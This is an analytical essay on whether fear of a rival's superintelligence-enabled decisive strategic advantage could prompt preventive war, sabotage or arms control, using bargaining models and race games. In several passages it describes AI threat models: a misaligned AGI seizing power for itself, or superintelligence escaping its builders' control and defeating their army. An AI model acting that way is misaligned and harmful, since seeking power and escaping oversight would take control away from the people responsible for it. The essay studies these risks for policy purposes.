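# Fear of Decisive Strategic Advantage from Superintelligence as a Motive for Deterrence and Arms Control

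## What a decisive strategic advantage is and why rivals might fear it

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. No state has ever held one over the whole world, but some strategists and AI researchers think the first state to control superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) might gain one. A government that believed this of a rival would have a strong reason to threaten it, sabotage its AI projects, or negotiate limits on both sides. Researchers disagree about whether governments would respond in these ways, and about what kind of agreement might follow if they did.

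### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches competent humans at most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher standard, requiring AGI to match the most competent humans. Superintelligence would far exceed either standard. The paper suggests it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

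The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. AI systems that do AI research can help build better systems, which then do that research better, and the same loop can apply to designing and manufacturing AI chips. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that could follow once AI systems do most AI research. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army. The dispute matters because most arguments for a decisive advantage depend heavily on speed.

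### When a lead becomes decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a definition quoted by Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis. Such an actor could dominate the world but might choose not to. Bostrom used a separate term, "singleton", for a world in which one decision-making agency is strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems, according to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the relevant chapter.

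Later definitions put more weight on duration. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires that the holder get its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. Whether a technology provides such an advantage also depends on the era. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

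Bostrom argues that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap in capability between the leading project and the next one, and that a faster takeoff widens this gap. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one six months behind the other. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. The ratio is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. Bostrom thought that leading projects had historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their followers, a lead that would be unremarkable in normal times but could be enormous during an intelligence explosion.

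Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's summary, objected that new technologies usually spread. Their inventors sell or lease them, other people catch up, and a small group ends up doing research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This is a good objection to the idea of a start-up taking over the world, but it is much weaker against a superpower, which begins with a large share of the world's output and weapons, needs a far smaller jump, and does not want to lease its best military technology to its enemies. Christiano acknowledged that wartime technologies sometimes stay within one country or coalition.

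States often lead their rivals in particular technologies without making them fear subjugation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The free world must prevail* (2024) that a country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it with strengths elsewhere. He thinks superintelligence would be different because it would speed up every branch of military research at once. A lead of one to three years, he argues, could give as large an advantage as the US-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 dead.

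Iraq is an awkward example, though, because the United States later went to war there again. Mateusz lists that second war with Vietnam and Afghanistan as cases in which a vastly stronger country failed to get the political result it wanted. That is a little harsh, since the war did topple a regime, but destroying an army is plainly different from controlling a country. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. They add that AI might not give such an advantage at all if it diffused gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did.

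*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear missiles. A state with a strategic monopoly could also prevent that retaliation. Against a nuclear-armed rival, only a strategic monopoly fits Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, though subnuclear dominance might be enough to frighten the rival's government.

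### What a frightened government can do

Besides trying to catch up, a government in this position can turn to deterrence, preventive action or arms control.

Deterrence means dissuading a rival from an act by threatening to punish it or make it fail. Under mutual assured destruction, for example, each nuclear power refrains from a nuclear attack because the other would reply in kind. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an AI counterpart, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

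Preventive action is force or sabotage used to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas pre-emption responds to an attack that is about to come. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered preventive action to cripple China's nuclear programme, which had not yet produced a bomb.

In arms control, rivals agree to limit what they build, test or deploy, usually with verification, which lets each party check that the others comply. Under the nuclear non-proliferation bargain, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology.

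Two fears could push a government towards any of these. One is fear of domination, that a rival state will control superintelligence and use it to subordinate one's own state. The other is fear of losing control, that superintelligence will escape human control and harm or destroy everyone, whoever built it. Bostrom illustrated the loss of control with gorillas. Their fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and humanity's fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues hold both fears. They write that a state endangers all the others if it loses control of its AI, and threatens the survival of its peers if it keeps control of a highly capable one.

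### How the idea moved from philosophy to strategy

Bostrom's chapter was mostly about whether one "project", which might be a small team, would get to dictate the future. He expected governments to take an interest, and thought large powers that saw an intelligence explosion coming might monitor the people involved or take over the work. But in the version of his argument that reached most readers, the machine itself held the advantage. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique, reconstructs that version in steps: a machine improves itself very fast, gains a decisive strategic advantage, and so determines the fate of humanity, probably with goals that humans do not share.

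In 2024, discussion shifted to states as the holders of such an advantage. Aschenbrenner wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage" that the United States had to win before China did. A few months later, *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to seek "robust military superiority" through AI. Neither essay used Bostrom's term, but Mateusz treats both as describing the same idea and credits them with making the race argument prominent. That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

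The strategy papers of 2025 considered how other states would react to one state's pursuit of superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argued that a race is self-defeating because, if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and governments are rational and know this, a state about to lose has a strong reason to start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues published their sabotage proposal two months later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reported that some key decision makers took a national bid for world-dominating advantage seriously, and objected that the AI might seize power for itself. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the winner could use threats or military force to shut down every other AI programme in the world. A rival could therefore fear permanently losing its chance to catch up, even if it were never conquered.

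All of this was remote speculation in 2014, but as of late 2026 AI does a growing share of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, although people still set the priorities. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that in November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. The United States leads, followed by China. A specialist quoted in ABC News's *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) called the gap "narrow and fragile", and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. A nine-month lead would make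 the leader about 1.7 times as capable as its rival if capability doubled yearly, and about 500 times as capable if it doubled monthly.

### Four links between fear and an agreement

A rival's fear of domination will end in restraint only if four conditions hold. The rival's leaders must expect the leading state to dominate them, be willing to run the risks of acting, and be able to act in time. The leading state must then stop or bargain. Different evidence bears on each condition.

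This expectation rests on several beliefs. Patell and Guest observe that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the leading state is on track to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If a government gave each belief a 50 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, it would put the overall danger at one in eight. It may also expect any advantage to be temporary. Technical assessments of submarines, missile defences and the pace of AI progress are evidence of what is possible, but they are not evidence of what leaders believe. Leaders act on their beliefs, so a perceived threat could provoke an attack even if a decisive advantage were impossible. Rivals can also misjudge the actors involved. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat human champions at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated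 a private company's achievement as an extension of American state power. Governments' statements and spending are better evidence of their beliefs, although governments exaggerate in public and keep secrets. Mateusz found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party on whether it would pursue such an AI, which could reflect either indifference or concealment.

Experts differ most on how willing a state would be to attack. Patell and Guest think that a government facing an existential threat might risk nuclear war to remove it. They place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the views they survey on how likely preventive conflict is, and a 2025 paper by Burdette and co-authors at the low end. Bargaining models can show when attacking would make sense for a state with given beliefs and expected losses, but the modeler has to supply both. History shows what leaders did when a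 rival neared a powerful new weapon, but there are few cases, and none of those weapons offered a serious prospect of permanent rule over everyone. Wargames let people with relevant experience work through the decision under pressure, but the designers usually tell them to assume that superintelligence is coming, which a real cabinet would argue about. Surveys record the opinions of people who face no consequences for their answers.

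To act against a project, a rival would have to find it, reach it, and set it back long enough to matter. Bostrom noted that very large projects might be easy to monitor, while small ones kept secret from the start might be hard to trace. The number of targets also matters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China, so a saboteur would have far more to do in China. Engineers can estimate the damage from a cyberattack or a strike on a data centre, and past sabotage campaigns give some idea of how long programmes take to recover. But neither shows how well today's AI companies could hide or rebuild, and the best-informed intelligence agencies publish the least.

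The last link gets the least attention in this literature and may be the weakest. A leading state under threat could halt and negotiate. It could also bury its data centres, speed up development, or retaliate, and the fear that was supposed to produce an agreement could then lead to war. Aschenbrenner expects the state to speed up. He thinks any arms control deal around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because "breakout", a dash past the agreed limit before the others can respond, is too easy and too tempting. Rivals have sometimes accepted limits in past arms control negotiations, though often on weapons that inspectors could count. Proposed AI agreements set out what the parties would have to limit and inspect, but they are not evidence that a government would sign if it believed it was months from permanent supremacy.

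## Why a state might act before its rival pulls ahead

A state on the verge of superintelligence cannot credibly promise never to use it against its rivals, because nobody could make it keep the promise once it had pulled ahead. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it applies to any state that is gaining power over its rivals. It is the main theoretical reason to expect that a government might attack a rival that has so far done it no harm.

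### Why there should be a bargain

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that can roughly foresee how a war would end should prefer a settlement to fighting. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Each can expect 40 from war, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states sometimes fail to agree on such a division. He thought the usual answers were inadequate. The lack of a world government, for example, explains why states are able to use force but not why they would choose something so destructive.

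Fearon found two answers convincing. One is that leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their opponents do not, and they have reasons to bluff. Just before their 1904 war with Japan, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. The Russians would have ignored Japanese boasts, and explaining Japan's war plan to them might have ruined the plan. AI could make such mistakes more common. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise. A government might even enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already hacked its systems.

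War can also result from a commitment problem, even when each side knows everything about the other. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that some wars begin as uncertainty decreases. British leaders spent much of the 1930s unsure how much Hitler wanted, and became readier to fight as they became surer. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east he did not "see any way of accommodating him". Better intelligence about a rival's AI programme might therefore prevent a war caused by a mistake, but could make a war over a real shift in power more likely.

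### A promise nobody can enforce

A rising state has good reason to appease a declining one that can still hurt it. It can concede a great deal this year and promise to be generous afterwards. But even if neither government is unusually greedy or dishonest, both know that next year, when the rising state is stronger, it will demand as much as the other will give up without a fight.

A declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. In Fearon's account, it attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over the oil supply. Similarly, a government could expect to lose its independence to a rival with superintelligence, even without a war.

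Fearon also applied the argument to 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to avoid an attack by promising restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have had little value because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon thought this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but he did not think it caused the First World War by itself, since Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

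Governments keep many promises that nobody enforces, often because they expect to deal with each other again and can punish cheating later. Fearon's comparison of states to two gunslingers shows when this incentive fails. Each gunslinger would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, which would leave the victim unable to retaliate. A lasting decisive strategic advantage would similarly leave the losing state with no later chance to punish the winner.

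A rising state could reduce its rival's incentive to act early by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this when they acquired territory, allowing their rivals matching gains as "compensation". A leader in AI might share its models or cap its computing power, but it would then give up the lead it had been racing for. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI itself might help countries make binding commitments. That would be very useful, but only if it happened before the leader was too far ahead to need an agreement.

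### When fighting pays

A small model makes the trade-off precise. Two states divide a stake every year, and the stake is worth 1. By fighting now, the declining state can win an expected share p of the stake this year and every year afterwards, at a one-off cost c, measured in years of the stake. If it waits, the most it can get is the whole stake this year and a smaller share, q, from next year on. The discount factor δ is the weight it gives to next year's stake relative to this year's. A yearly income of 1 for ever is then worth 1/(1 − δ), so the two choices are worth:

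Fighting now: p/(1 − δ) − c

Waiting: 1 + δq/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging shows that the declining state fights when

p − δq > (1 − δ)(1 + c)

Powell argues that a temporarily weak state can offer at most everything it has now, plus whatever it will have no reason to take back later. If that is worth less than what the other state can seize by force, no bargain will hold.

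Suppose δ is 0.9, so the whole future stream is worth 10 years of the stake, and p is 0.5. If the declining state expects its share to collapse to 0.05, the left side is 0.455, and fighting is worthwhile at any cost below 3.55 years of the stake. If it expects a slide to 0.4, the left side is 0.14 and the limit is only 0.4 years, or less than five months. A government with the same army could therefore reasonably start a ruinous war if it expected the collapse but accept the smaller decline.

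These limits apply if the rival hands over the entire stake this year to keep the peace. If the rival concedes nothing and the declining state keeps its half for one more year, the limits rise to 4.05 and 0.9.

The model also assumes that later shares follow power. Many weak countries live comfortably beside strong ones, and a state that expected to do the same would set q well above its chances in a war. But q could also be lower than those chances. In Fearon's version, the stronger state later takes everything it can without provoking a war, so a rival that dreads the losses from fighting gets less than its military odds would suggest. With the numbers above, even a slide to a 40 percent chance of victory would then justify a war with losses worth up to 4 years of the stake. The declining state does better in Powell's version because it makes the offers. However patient it is, it will not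 fight over the collapse if war would destroy more than about 31 percent of the stake's value, or over the slide if war would destroy more than about 9 percent. A large gap in power is dangerous in both versions, but the danger of a moderate gap depends heavily on which state sets the terms.

Peace can also be expensive. Powell observed that a state might prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If a country had to spend a tenth of the stake's annual value every year to keep up in AI, its spending would eventually add up to a full year's value.

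### Nuclear war and cheap sabotage

All-out preventive war between nuclear-armed states would far exceed these limits. A state with an even chance of winning would accept losses worth at most four years of the stake, even if it expected to lose everything from next year on. In Powell's version, no shift in power, however large, justifies a war that destroys half the stake's value. A nuclear exchange could destroy much more than that, including cities and people that were never part of the dispute. So if each side can still retaliate after being hit, neither has a reason under this theory to start a nuclear war over AI. Fearon has since argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence.

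A government might still think that subjugation is much worse than losing the stake. Suppose it thinks a year under foreign domination is as bad as a year with the whole stake is good, and it expects to be dominated if it waits or if it fights now and loses. The limit then doubles from 4 years to 8. Leaders may also weigh the losses differently than their citizens do. Powell showed that a faction in power can prefer war to a settlement that is better for the country, if winning would improve its chances of staying in office.

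Most leaders would have a choice between doing nothing and taking some smaller step that might escalate. Suppose a state that committed sabotage would lose a tenth of a year's stake through reprisals and lost trade, and would lose 20 years' stake in a nuclear war. The expected loss from sabotage is then 0.1 plus 20 times the chance of nuclear war. A state confident that sabotage would preserve the present balance could accept up to a 17 percent chance of nuclear war if it otherwise expected the collapse to 0.05, but only 1.5 percent if it expected the slide to 0.4.

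Those numbers are frightening, but they depend on the sabotage working. If it has a 50 percent chance of preventing the collapse, the acceptable risk drops from 17 percent to 7 percent. If it is certain to work but preserves the old balance for only three years, the acceptable risk is below 1 percent. A cheap attack is therefore tempting mainly when it is likely to work and its effects would last.

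### A shift that may not come, and may not be visible

Fearon's model assumes that the date of the change in power is known, but no government watching a rival's AI laboratories would know it. Suppose the collapse to 0.05 happens with probability π, and otherwise the balance stays where it is. The highest acceptable loss from fighting is then 4.05π − 0.5, measured in years of the stake. If π is 50 percent, this is about 1.5 years. If the collapse depends on three successive beliefs, each held at 50 percent, π is one in eight and the acceptable loss is practically zero, or about half a year if the rival makes no concessions in the meantime.

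Rearranging the formula shows how sure of the collapse a government would need to be before acting. It would need to be about 86 percent sure before starting a war that would lose it 3 years of the stake, but only 15 percent sure before carrying out a reliable act of sabotage that would lose it a tenth of a year. Governments could reasonably act on weak evidence if they expected to lose little by acting.

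Waiting for better evidence is often sensible, especially if AI advances slowly. But if the decisive change took only a few months, the evidence might arrive too late to act on. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong, or it could discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

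How much the rival can hide also matters. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, objected that earlier theorists had treated shifts in power as something that happens to states, like differences in economic growth. As *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains their point, shifts big and fast enough to create a serious danger of war almost always come from a decision to invest in military power. The threat of an attack might therefore persuade a state not to build.

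In Debs and Monteiro's model, peace prevails if rivals can see whether a state is investing in a new weapon. The state does not start building because it knows they would attack if it did, so they have no reason to attack. If it can build in secret, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before they find out. Its rivals know this, and may strike without conclusive evidence that it is building anything. They could therefore mistakenly attack a state that was not building a weapon, even though they had made the best use of what they knew.

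Rivals could see only part of a bid for superintelligence. Satellites can find a very large data centre, but they cannot show whether the AI systems inside have begun to improve themselves, or whether researchers have found a way to do more with less computing power. A government could truthfully deny that it was close and have no way to prove it. Debs and Monteiro's result is therefore a strong argument for inspections, if the attack their model relies on is a credible threat. If rivals could see a project clearly but not stop it, transparency would not deter anyone from building.

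Intentions are even harder to observe. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether its interests conflict with those of its rising rival. The declining state can respond with limited containment short of war. This gives a hostile rising state less reason to feign friendship, so cooperative behaviour becomes a better sign of good intentions. Even if the shift in power is large, preventive war is rational in the model only when the rising state is known to have incompatible goals. This is reassuring for ordinary rivalries, but it would be less so if superintelligence could secure one country's power permanently, because good behaviour by today's leaders is poor evidence about whoever will be in charge in 30 years.

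Researchers have had trouble testing this theory on past wars. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that the theory concerns how leaders expected the balance of power to change, while the available statistics mostly record the actual balance at the time. The same problem arises with AI, where analysts can count spending on chips but have to infer what leaders expect those chips to do.

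### The conditions that make an attack likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies the theory to AGI and analyses three scenarios in which the pressure to attack could lead to war. Its framework has four variables, described in a passage that *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes from the version published by the research organisation RAND.

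Leaders have more reason to attack if they expect the shift in power to be large, rapid and lasting. In the model above, this means that q drops to a low value next year and stays there. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that is behind has time to catch up, so its leaders can wait.

A state's decision to attack also depends on how well the attack would work. If progress towards AGI depends on a few enormous data centres, hitting them might do serious damage. Dispersed, hardened and duplicate sites would make an attack less useful and more expensive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) go further and recommend making the whole AI ecosystem more resilient to avoid strategic disaster, whatever the pace of progress. This would probably make a surprise attack less likely, but it would also weaken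 the threat that, in Debs and Monteiro's model, keeps a state from building in the first place.

The third variable is the harm an attacker would suffer, which depends mostly on the victim's response. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expected AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies set on destroying them and believed they could use force without starting a general war. Leaders would need to believe both, and the second is hard to believe when the target is a nuclear power.

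The last variable is whether leaders think conflict is inevitable, either as war or as excessive demands from a stronger rival. A government that expects to fight eventually cannot avoid war by waiting, and can only choose whether to fight while it is still strong. This belief could make even a moderate decline a reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash find that preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops AGI first. They still judge the overall probability of war to be low. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

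The finding about monopolies implies that the leading state is the more likely attacker, which weakens the case for expecting fear of domination to restrain it. In the model, if the leader could secure 0.9 of the stake by attacking now but would get only 0.5 once its rival also had AGI, it would gain from attacking as long as its losses from fighting were worth less than 3.5 years of the stake. That limit is almost the same as for the state facing a fall from 0.5 to 0.05. This suggests that the two states would have about equally strong motives to attack, but the leader might also have AI that made its attack more effective and protected it from retaliation.

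Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from the RAND research that convincing leaders AGI will transform the world could make them more likely to attack, so experts who brief them may be increasing the danger. But leaders who are not told would have no reason to accept limits on their own programmes, and they might find out suddenly, when a rival succeeds.

### Would leaders do it over superintelligence?

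Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars in the past because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They give several reasons to doubt that states would do so over superintelligence, including that policymakers have never dealt with it and may dismiss it as science fiction. This disbelief would make policymakers careless about losing control of AI, but it would also keep them from starting a war to stop a rival from building superintelligence. That safeguard is less dependable now that AI companies openly report how much of their research is done by their own AI systems.

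Rendall and colleagues also doubt that an attack would succeed. Cyberattacks might not be enough to eliminate a rival's AI programme. Bombing its data centres might do more, but the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over "ostensibly harmless activity". An AI laboratory is not obviously a military target, and most of what it produces has civilian uses. A government that attacked one would have to explain to its allies and its own public why it had risked their lives to stop such work.

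Prosperity could also weaken the motive to fight. Rendall and colleagues suggest that rapid growth might largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. In the model, if the stake grew tenfold, a share of 0.05 would be worth as much as half of the old stake, and fighting to prevent the collapse would no longer be worthwhile, however small the losses from war. This should reassure a government that mainly wants wealth, but much less so one that wants to stay independent or doubts that its rival would leave it even a twentieth.

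On the other side, Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles removed. They think a state might take a similar risk rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's leading AIs were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. The crisis is better evidence that leaders will run nuclear risks than that they would do so over AI. President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and he could demand that the Soviets ship them home. It is much less clear what evidence would convince a cabinet that an intelligence explosion had begun, or what the other side could hand over to end the crisis.

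Fear could also cause a war even if no state decided on a preventive one. Rendall and colleagues warn that worries about a disarming first strike might make governments quick to attack in a crisis, even if those worries were unfounded. Powell explains that when striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike instead, and so in effect accepts a sudden loss of power each time it chooses to negotiate. A weaker state that was losing ground might even automate launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system, to make sure it could still retaliate.

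Taiwan is the most likely place for such a crisis. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of war between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a confrontation there more likely to turn into war. This scenario fits Fearon's reading of 1914 better than a sudden attack on a data centre does. If the two countries were already close to fighting over the island, the fear of falling permanently behind in AI could persuade one of them that it was better to fight now than later.

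## How fear of domination differs from fear of losing control of AI

In the bargaining models of preventive war, a rival's superintelligence is dangerous because the rival would control it, whereas many AI researchers worry more that nobody would be able to control it. Either fear could lead a government to try to stop a foreign AI project, but the two fears lead to conflicting policies on the government's own project and on whom it should work with.

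### Whose AI is dangerous

A government that fears domination is afraid of the people who would command a rival's superintelligence. Building superintelligence first would remove most of that danger, so this fear easily becomes an argument for racing. When a government fears losing control, the danger is the AI itself, and being first doesn't help because an AI that escapes from the country's own laboratory is as deadly as one that escapes from a rival's.

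If two states reach superintelligence in the same month and stay level, neither can subjugate the other. But parity does not reduce the risk of losing control, and a close race probably increases it, because a side that stopped for safety tests would fall behind. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival that would otherwise attack might hold off if it thought it could still win, but the race would have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

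The two fears also lead to different views of an ally's AI project. A British government that feared Chinese domination could welcome an American project. If it feared losing control of AI, the builder's nationality would matter only if American engineers were more careful than Chinese ones. Even a government that fears only domination has some reason to worry about an ally's project. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their own country too, which would make a coup far more likely. Foreign allies would be even less able to restrain them than their fellow citizens would.

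The two fears differ most in how they respond to progress on alignment. An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Better alignment makes loss of control less likely, but it also makes the AI more dependable as a weapon. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a misaligned AGI might seize power for itself, since power is useful for almost any goal, while an aligned one could help its operators seize power. They do not think this tradeoff is inevitable, but they argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. An American official who mainly fears rogue AI should therefore welcome an alignment breakthrough in China, while one who mainly fears Chinese domination should be alarmed by it.

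### A race between two states

A simple game with illustrative payoffs shows how the two fears interact. Two states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If only one state gets superintelligence and it keeps control, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both hold back, or both race evenly and keep control, neither comes out ahead and each gets 0. If either state loses control, both lose 100. The chance of losing control is x, which for now is the same whether one state races or both do.

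| What happens | Expected payoff to a state | If x is 5% | If x is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 10 − 110x | 4.5 | −12 |
| Only its rival races | −10 − 90x | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | −100x | −5 | −20 |

Racing alone beats mutual restraint only if 10 − 110x is above zero, so the risk x must be below about 9.1 percent. Below that point, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. At a risk of 5 percent, both race and each expects to lose 5.

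Above a risk of 9.1 percent, the game becomes a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which neither state wants to race alone but each will race if it expects the other to. At a risk of 20 percent, a state that holds back while its rival races has an expected payoff of −28, compared with −20 if it races too, because the catastrophe is equally likely either way and racing at least avoids domination. For restraint to last, each state must be 90 percent sure that its rival will hold back if the risk is 10 percent, but only 40 percent sure if the risk is 20 percent.

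Now suppose that a second racer doubles the risk. At 20 percent, joining the race gives −40, which is worse than letting the rival race alone. With these payoffs, restraint is each state's best choice at any risk above 9.1 percent, whatever the other does. If the second racer raises the risk by only half, the trust dilemma lasts until x reaches 16.7 percent, and restraint is best above that. It therefore matters a great deal whether a second project adds to the risk of disaster or only adds a competitor.

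The result changes again if a state fears domination more strongly, counting a rival's success as a loss of 50 instead of 10. It will then join a race that its rival has started at any risk up to 33 percent, even though joining doubles that risk. People have long disagreed about whether to risk catastrophe to avoid domination. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" in discussing how much risk leaders might tolerate. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere and thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

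The game also shows how partial progress on alignment could backfire if it makes superintelligence look usable without making it safe. Suppose both states are holding back because the risk is 20 percent, and researchers then reduce it to 5 percent. Each state now does better by racing alone than by holding back, so both race, and each one's expected value falls from 0 to −5. If researchers had reduced the risk to 0.1 percent, each state would have expected to lose only 0.1 from the race.

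### What the published models assume

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, that governments are rational and well informed, and that states put survival first. They do not estimate the chance of losing control, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it both more likely and more harmful. A system that could defeat every army and competing AI would probably have improved extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. If it escaped, it could also defeat its maker's army. They also cite the dangers of war and of a domestic seizure of power.

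In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and holding back alone 0. (Their table fits this argument only if each pair gives the column player's payoff first.) They say that any non-negligible chance of these disasters is enough to make each state hold back if the other does. That doesn't follow, because a 5 percent chance of catastrophe isn't negligible, yet a state still does better by racing alone in the game above. The dangers have to outweigh the prize for winning alone, a stronger claim whose truth depends on how much a government values that prize.

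Another of their examples shows how much trust holding back can require. In it, the United States thinks that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building it if the United States does not. If American leaders think subjugation is as bad as extinction, they will go ahead, and they would hold back only if they put China's chance below 10 percent.

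Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, take it for granted that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each chooses only whether to work at a normal pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. The winner gets A and the loser gets a smaller benefit, B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the added danger. Let s be the chance that a country working at the normal pace still beats one that accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

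(0.5 − s)(A − B) > c

The left side is the expected gain from accelerating while the other country does not. If A is 100, B is 20 and s is 25 percent, the gain is 20, so both countries accelerate when the shared cost is below 20. When the cost is higher, the model becomes a coordination game in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, but both countries are better off with restraint.

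This gives policymakers a clear question to ask, but the model leaves out much of the fear of domination because it assumes B is always positive, meaning that the loser still benefits from using the winner's AGI. A government that expected subjugation might set B at −100, which would raise the gain from accelerating in this example from 20 to 50. The model also assumes that a second country's acceleration adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge might be wrong. If the second country's acceleration doubled the shared cost, restraint would become the best choice for both countries wherever the original model has a coordination game.

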